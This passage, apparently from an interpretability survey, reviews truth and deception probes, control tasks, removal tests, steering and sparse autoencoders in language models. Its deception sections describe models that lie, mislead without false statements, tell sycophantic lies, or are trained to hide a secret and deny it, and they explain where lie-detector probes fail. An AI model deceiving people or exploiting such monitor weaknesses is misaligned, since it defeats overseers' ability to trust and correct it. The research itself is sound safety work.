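A statement is true when exactly one of the two middle columns contains "Yes". The same exclusive-or hid the colour of the discs in Othello-GPT. If a layer represented only association and negation, each along its own direction, it would contain everything needed to determine whether a statement is true, but no linear probe could read the answer.

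Real models also have a direction for truth itself. As Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that truth takes up two dimensions. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let s be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then

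t·g + t·s·q,

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is negated. In the table, t·s is 1 for the two statements about France and −1 for the two about Japan, so q effectively represents association.

A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction g + q, but true and false negated statements differ along g − q. If g and q are perpendicular, the dot product of these two directions is |g|² − |q|². When q is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

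*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found this reversal in a small language model. It measured each direction by its AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, fitted to both kinds, had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements.

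Poulis and colleagues have since shown that the two-dimensional picture depends on the layer. In layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, q explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. In layer 12, which the 2024 study had examined, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, g became dominant, and probes trained on affirmative statements began to work on negated ones. The researchers conclude that the two dimensions reflect a transitional stage. The model seems to compute something like association first and truth a few layers later.

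Model size matters too. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons in a model with 13 billion weights, but in the same direction in one with 70 billion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly hypothesises that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. The general direction has limits even in the later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes generalised much less well when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many cities in a list are in Germany.

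### Does the model use the truth direction?

Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding a truth direction to the models' activations while the models judged whether false translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", were true. In the smaller model, a direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model was as confident as it is about real truths. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements had an effect of 0.97.

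These effects are large, but some of the truth direction's influence may come from how plausible the text is. The researchers fitted another direction to text that made no factual claims and was labelled only by whether its last word was likely. This direction was poor at classifying statements as true or false, yet its effects were 0.70 and 0.54.

Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labelled data can never fully solve this, because researchers can label only statements they are sure about. On such data, "true" and "true and easily verified" give the same labels. ARC's problem arises here too, because the overseer needs the probe for questions that people cannot answer, and the training data has to leave those out.

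### What deception probes learn from

Even a perfect truth probe would not be a complete lie detector. A model may say something false because it is mistaken, or mislead people without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably mislead people this way. Much of the work since 2025 has therefore looked for deception directly.

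A widely used example is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025), often called the Apollo probe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes its training. The model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement with its last five words missing. The probe learns to use the activations on the last few tokens to tell which instruction the model received. The training data therefore contains no complete lies, and the probe could learn to detect a model that is ready to deceive, one that is playing a dishonest character, or just one whose prompt contains the word "deceptive".

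*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reported that the probe nevertheless transferred well to scenarios in which models deceived strategically, with AUCs from 0.96 to 0.999. The paper had also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

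Other probes learn from different contrasts. For Cooney and colleagues' "Did-You-Lie" probe, a researcher asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the model's answer. Its training examples include models told to lie and then confess, and models told to lie and then deny it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ most in their training data.

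Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia and on models trained to keep a secret. One of the trained models believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance:

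| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, which gave this method an advantage.

The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. The Apollo probe was also near chance when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, so it struggles with this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in that test, so training the secret into the model probably weakened that probe. The Apollo probe still had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies. It scored many lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations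 was wrong for separating the two.

Some earlier tests may have understated how well probes detect lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may only learn to produce the sentence, and it is not lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Checking what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build such tests only from lies they can already detect another way.

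### One state or several

A model instructed to lie may simultaneously recognise that a statement is false, play a dishonest character and follow an order to give wrong answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) separates the first two, with one direction for knowledge and another for persona. A probe trained only on instructed lies could rely on any of these three internal states.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt. The best single probe improved the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

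In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts or facts about fictional worlds, generally worked on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the instruction. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

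This last result does not establish that the model has a single variable for truth. Suppose truth moves the activations along (1, 0) in factual statements and along (0, 1) in sycophantic answers. A probe for either kind is useless on the other, but a probe with weights (1, 1) works for both, even though the model has no variable common to them. Ying and colleagues suggest something similar to explain their steering results. Steering a smaller Llama model along most of the specialised directions made it slightly better at preferring correct answers, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

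*The Truth Was Never Gone* provides better evidence for a usable truth variable. In honest contexts, the true answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe trained only on those contexts can learn either. When the model lies, the two are opposites, and such a probe scored near zero in the final layer. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts had an AUC of 1.000 in that layer, even for a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. The layer still contained information about the truth, and the first probe failed because of its training data, as happened with negation. However, an overseer may not have labelled examples of the kind of lie they need to detect.

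*Rift* (2026) also provides evidence for a shared signal. It describes each activation by its similarity to 48 reference examples, which makes different models comparable, and finds that a deception probe built on one family of models works on two others and across languages. But the models were small, and they lied only when instructed to, so the shared signal could be the response to an instruction.

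There is now fairly good evidence that larger models compute something close to truth for simple facts, and that a linear probe can read it in the right layers. The evidence on deception fits several partly separate states better than a single one. A more direct test would be to leave whole types of deception out of a probe's training data. If the types share a variable, adding more of the other types to the training data should steadily improve the probe's performance on the missing ones.

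How much this matters depends on how the overseer wants to use the probe. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. A probe that tracks general misbehaviour could satisfy the weak hope, but the strong hope requires reading the belief itself. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

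## How a probe for a chosen variable goes wrong

Several of the probes for truth and deception looked accurate until researchers tried them on negated statements or on lies that models had been trained to tell. Probes for other variables fail in similar ways, and a probe's score alone, high or low, is not enough to identify the cause.

### Missing a variable that is there

A probe can score low on a variable the network does represent. Linear probes could barely decode Othello-GPT's board until researchers relabelled the discs, but a researcher who gets a low score does not know in advance whether other labels or a non-linear probe would raise it.

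*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model represents the options it does not choose. The model read a description of a small world with several paths and picked one. Sion then probed the activations just before the answer to find where an unchosen path led. The first probe was right on 2% of 293 test pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. A probe that does worse than such a baseline is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

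A follow-up had the opposite flaw, because a probe that could identify the chosen path could get the answer by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the right answer changed but the activations marking the candidate paths stayed identical, so elimination could not beat 50%. The probe scored 52.1%, consistent with chance, although it had passed its positive controls, which check that a probe can find something researchers know is there. Sion does not conclude from this that the model lacks such representations. Positive controls are the best remedy for this kind of failure, but they need to resemble the variable in question, because a probe that can find an easy variable may still miss a difficult one.

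### Learning the task instead of reading the answer

A more flexible probe is less likely to miss a variable, but it may itself learn to compute the variable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed the 2018 language model ELMo for parts of speech, using 45 labels. They also created a control task by giving every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be a verb, for instance. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

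| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes did about equally well on the real labels. But the large non-linear probe could memorise random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten neurons made the probe much less able to memorise random labels and barely lowered its accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training, did not help, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

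Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps a probe that memorises.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that each word has only one label in a control task, while in the real task a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A probe then does best by memorising each word's label and guessing the most common label for new words, which makes the control task quite different from the real one.

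*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which turns probing into a prompting task, scored 74.48% on random labels. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether random labels measure only the probe, since a probe should then learn them equally well from any activations. In Hewitt and Liang's results, however, the same linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right from ELMo's first layer but only 65.2% from its second.

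*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that does not require tuning the probe's size. It measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs many bits, even if it becomes very accurate.

### Information the network does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is available. To test whether a network's output depends on it, researchers can remove it and measure the effect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured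 BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which had been about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

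A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but removing this information from BERT did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

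Elazar and colleagues added a second control, in which they gave the removed labels back and retrained the output layer. This restored accuracy to 92.7% for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so they had also removed other information when they removed grammatical relations.

Removal tests can miss a variable the network uses. The results in the table come from removing information near the end of BERT, and the researchers suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. In those tests, BERT could also see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, so a non-linear copy may survive.

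### Strong and weak signals

In all these tests, the researchers chose which variable to look for in advance, and the activations themselves can bias that choice. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. The network learned both perfectly and used the same kind of weighted sum as the final step for each.

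Even so, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one explained only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). When the researchers plotted the layer's activity along the two directions with the most variance, the points formed two clusters according to the easy property and showed no clear sign of the hard one.

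The gap arises partly because the network learns easy properties first. It narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard property first. A network can also compute a hard property in several ways, each with different intermediate steps. For example, it can compute "exactly one of x and y" as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x". When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first and also counted every pattern of that property's inputs, the gap disappeared.

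Rare properties also take up less variance than equally difficult common ones. But the bias is not universal. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster.

A linear probe with the right labels can still find the hard property, since the network's output layer reads it with a weighted sum. The bias is more of a problem for methods that start with the largest patterns in the activations or compare networks by their overall similarity. In one such comparison, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the variables that are easiest to detect.

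Variance is a poor measure of importance here. A much smaller push flipped the network's answer about the hard property without changing its answer about the easy one. Ignoring variance would not help, because many of the small signals are noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts the known variables do not explain. In their small network, changing the easy property never affects the answer about the other four entries, so a researcher who had found only the easy property would know something was missing.

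### A weekend on the weekday circle

A probe may also pick up a side effect of a richer shape. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. Suppose that the circle has a radius of 1, the days are evenly spaced, and Saturday and Sunday are on either side of 0°. A researcher who wants to find "weekend" trains a linear probe, which settles on the direction halfway between them, (1, 0). Each day's score is the cosine of its angle:

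| Days | Distance from 0° | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday and Sunday | 25.7° | 0.90 |
| Friday and Monday | 77.1° | 0.22 |
| Thursday and Tuesday | 128.6° | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | 180° | −1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is perfectly accurate, but the model may never use the category "weekend". A probe for any other pair of neighbouring days, such as "Tuesday or Wednesday", would work just as well.

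Random labels would not reveal the problem. Of the 21 possible pairs of days, 14 are not neighbours, and no linear probe in this plane can separate those pairs from the other five days. The probe would therefore fail on most random pairs, making "weekend" look selective. Other pairs of neighbouring days would be a better comparison.

A removal test could also be misleading. Removing the direction (1, 0) flattens the circle onto a line, with Monday at 0.97 and Tuesday at 0.78, reducing the distance between them from 0.87 to 0.19. A model that uses the circle to tell the days apart would probably make more mistakes, even if it did not use the weekend distinction. Elazar and colleagues' second control would help, because giving the model the weekend labels would not restore the difference between Monday and Tuesday.

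Steering along the probe's direction moves activations off the circle. To raise Monday's score to 0.90, we have to add 0.68 to its first coordinate, which moves it to (0.90, 0.97), well outside the circle. Adding the same vector to Wednesday moves it to (−0.32, 0), deep inside. Monday's new angle is about 47°, closer to Sunday's angle than to Monday's original one. The model might therefore answer "Sunday", which would seem to confirm that it has a variable for weekends. A rotation around the circle would describe the change better.

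### When a missing concept makes known ones clash

Probing for several variables at once does not solve the problem if the list leaves out a variable that affects the others. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North Pole and the South Pole. Measured along the surface of a globe with radius 1, the two distances always add up to π, so when one falls, the other rises. At a depth d, measured along a smaller sphere, they add up to π(1 − d), so travelling straight down shortens both. This makes no sense to the traveller, who has no concept of depth.

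Parisini and colleagues call a hidden concept frustrating if its relationships to two known concepts suggest the wrong sign for the relationship between them. For example, if the two distances each have a similarity of −0.5 to depth, the product of those similarities is +0.25, which suggests that the distances should rise and fall together. If the distances' similarity to each other is actually −0.3, depth is frustrating, and the strength of the frustration is 0.25. Three quantities can all be negatively related to one another without contradiction, but frustration is a sign that the known concepts alone are not enough to understand how they relate.

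To measure frustration, the researchers trained models that predict the known concepts from activations, as linear probes do, and then predict an outcome from those concepts alone. They compared the probes' directions with an SAE's. Ordinary angles between directions did not detect frustration reliably, so the researchers gave more weight to differences that affect the outcome, as measured by a separate classifier with access to all the activations. In 600 simulated datasets, a frustrating hidden concept made the models limited to known concepts less accurate but did not make the task harder for the classifier, so the activations contained information that the list of concepts lacked.

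Two other tests used real data. In one, the models had to detect sarcasm in news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, and the hidden concept was the intensity of the sentiment. In the other, they had to tell photographs of gulls from terns by the birds' white upper parts and gull-like shape, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the hidden concept reduced the frustration between the other two concepts.

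The evidence from these tests is weak. Each gave a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual limit of 0.05, from ten training runs with overlapping data. The researchers also chose hidden concepts they already knew were frustrating, so the tests do not show that the method can discover an unknown one. The measure depends heavily on the separate classifier. If that classifier is linear, the measure considers only whether each direction pushes towards or away from the outcome, and the signs can never clash. A score of zero therefore does not mean that the list of concepts is complete.

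### Interventions that fit any algorithm

Researchers often follow a successful probe with an intervention, but interventions can also be too flexible. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable and train a mapping that locates this variable in the activations. They then copy its value from one input to another. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

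*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task if the mapping can be any reversible function. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The mapping can then work like a lookup table, using the activations to identify both inputs and choosing new activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. A perfect result may therefore reflect only the mapping, rather than how the network solves the task.

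Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. Their proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. A non-linear mapping matched this algorithm perfectly even to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's ability.

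Testing on new inputs can help, depending on how they differ from the training inputs. The non-linear mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names, even for the random models, but failed when the names had not appeared in training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also argues that a successful mapping is not enough, and that the representation's role in how the model generalises matters too. According to the paper, the right restrictions on mappings will probably vary between systems and tasks.

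Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that restricting the mapping to linear functions is not completely safe either. Suppose one activation records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (1), but later layers ignore it. Another makes the next verb singular (−1) or plural (1). "The man" then gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). A linear change of variables can express the same information by keeping the first number and replacing the second with the sum of the two, which gives (−1, −2) and (1, 0). If we copy the woman's sum into the man's sentence, we get (−1, 0). Converting back to the original variables gives (−1, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender for this.

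Sutter and colleagues found a mapping of this kind for gender and verbs in a real language model. They also found one for a variable that researchers might expect, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Removing the carry in 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 81, and their mapping reliably produced such changes in Llama 3.1 8B. But one direction separated the sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10.

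Removing both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model does not need them for addition, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers suspect that probes have the same weakness, because a probe's direction might happen to steer an unrelated output.

### Steering that works only on average

A common way to make a steering vector is to take pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one not, and average the differences between their activations. Earlier studies found that such vectors often work on average but have little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B.

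Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answers were well separated along the steering vector. The vectors Braun made from seven types of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector's success does not show that it is the model's own direction for the behaviour. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

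The weekday circle shows how this could happen. The steps from Monday to Sunday and from Friday to Saturday both lead to the weekend, but they are 77° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.22. Averaging them cancels the sideways movement that would keep each day on the circle. The weekend and weekdays are perfectly separated in this example, so good separation does not guarantee good steering. Before relying on a steering vector, researchers can check how closely the individual difference vectors align. They should report how the steering vector's effect varies between inputs as well as its average effect.

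### Why researchers still use probes

Probes remain useful despite these problems. A linear probe needs only labelled examples and saved activations, and researchers can train one for every layer without changing the model. It also tests whether a simple function can read a particular kind of information at a particular place in the model, which is sometimes what matters. For example, someone who wants a warning when a model lies needs a probe for lying, even if the model represents deception in different variables.

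Controls also catch many of the errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a way to check probes, and treats results with low selectivity as inconclusive. But a control can rule out only the shortcut it tests for, so researchers have to consider which shortcuts their data allow.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly without writing the reasoning out. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by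 an average AUC difference of 0.26 in one of the two language models tested and 0.28 in the other, so the real probes had learned more than the position.

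## Finding structure without a list of variables

A control can show that a probe did not find the variable a researcher chose, but it cannot identify a better one. Other methods start from the network instead of a list of variables. They still rely on assumptions about the form a variable takes, which also affect the results.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a is an activation vector, â is the SAE's rebuilt version of it and the feature strengths z₁, z₂, … are never negative, training in the classic form minimises

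|a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The second term penalizes active features. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes reconstruction errors larger. All directions in the dictionary have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

This objective assumes that activations are sums of directions and that the sparsest accurate description is the best one. It does not depend on what the network does with the activations. Bhalla and colleagues contrast this objective with dictionaries that treat concepts as points and represent activations only as weighted averages of those points. Each SAE design adds its own assumptions. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features, so it uses as many features for a comma as for a physicist's name. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that the encoder's design determines where in activation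 space a feature can be active. In the classic SAE, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept by itself only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Researchers can build in better assumptions, as with block-sparse featurizers for curved features, but they have to know something about the structure first.

The penalty can favour the wrong features even when the network uses sums of directions. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with one feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ on a blue square. A single "blue square" feature, halfway between the two directions and with strength √2, gives the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41λ. For three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but an SAE with room for nine gets a lower loss by learning one for each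 combination.

### Larger dictionaries and missing cases

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. Eight of these SAEs were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 and had between 768 and 98,304 features.

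Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these to the smaller SAE usually made it more accurate, so it had been missing information. The other features overlapped with ones it already had, and some were narrower versions of them. In earlier work, for instance, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had split into three, one of them for digits. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble one for "blue" and one for "square".

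Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives the right units and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task, but they did not test the very largest SAEs.

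A more serious fault appears when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its feature for "short" and switch off the general feature for that word. This lowers the penalty for the same reason as in the "blue square" example. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. In a test with four known features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

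They found the same thing in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature detected words starting with S fairly well (F1 score 0.81) but did not fire on "short". The feature for "short" was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for S as the main feature was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much along the probe's direction. Switching it off had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had little effect.

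Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. None of the SAEs' first-letter features did as well as linear probes. A feature used to monitor for deception, for example, might not activate on the kinds of deception that have features of their own.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. For a small model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them. For Llama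 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

The classic penalty gave more consistent features than TopK. Some easily interpreted features appeared in only one of two SAEs, so a researcher who trained only the other would have missed them. One such feature was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

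But two dictionaries can fail to match even if they describe the same part of activation space. Suppose one has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions that span the same space. The highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so the sets share no features under the 0.7 rule.

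Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model and dictionary were small, and overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none:

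| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| How often they fire | 0.44% of tokens | 0.18% of tokens |
| Descriptions that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective dimensions, as a share of the total | 80–81% | 59–65% |

The unstable features filled a smaller space, and that space was similar from run to run even though the individual directions were not. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity, still harmed the model's predictions much less. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs, it was more stable and about as accurate.

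This is a good partial defence of SAEs, because different SAEs seem to consistently find the features that matter most to the model. It is less reassuring for someone looking for unfamiliar variables, because a rare but important one could easily be among the unstable features.

### Labels and random data

SAEs produce too many features for people to examine, so researchers usually have a language model label them, as Simon and Zou did for proteins. Researchers then test whether a model can use a feature's label to pick out other passages that activate it. Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't, and the average score was 0.72 out of 1.

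An SAE does not need human vocabulary to find features, but researchers use it to label them. If a feature represents a variable that has no name, its label will be the nearest familiar phrase, which may still score well. Researchers also tend to label a feature using the passages that activate it most strongly, and these will not show that a "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

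Most labels describe what activates a feature instead of what the feature does. In an example from a 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model has to name the colour of grass. Two features fire on the word "green", have similar top examples and promote similar words, but features this similar can still affect the model's behaviour differently. Neuron labels have the same problem. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" to the output both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, but its automated description does not mention the name. Cammarata found that a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the labelling tool used only earlier text, when often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

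A plausible label is also weak evidence that the network learned anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probes and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Researchers can guard against such false findings by running the same analysis on a random network, as Simon and Zou did by shuffling the weights of their protein model.

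Striking geometric patterns need a similar check. One paper reported that language models represent categories as the corners of regular shapes, and that the directions for general and specific concepts are at right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same shapes and right angles with random concepts in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*.

The cause was whitening, a step that rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. When a whitened space has many dimensions, almost any two vectors in it are nearly perpendicular. The typical cosine between random vectors in d dimensions is about 1/√d, so in 2,000 dimensions it is about 0.02, or just over one degree from a right angle. The endpoints of perpendicular vectors of equal length also form a regular shape. For three vectors, it is an equilateral triangle. The original results may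 still describe the embeddings correctly, but they are not evidence of how a model organises concepts.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, and the units being studied don't change with the SAE's random seed. Several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too early.

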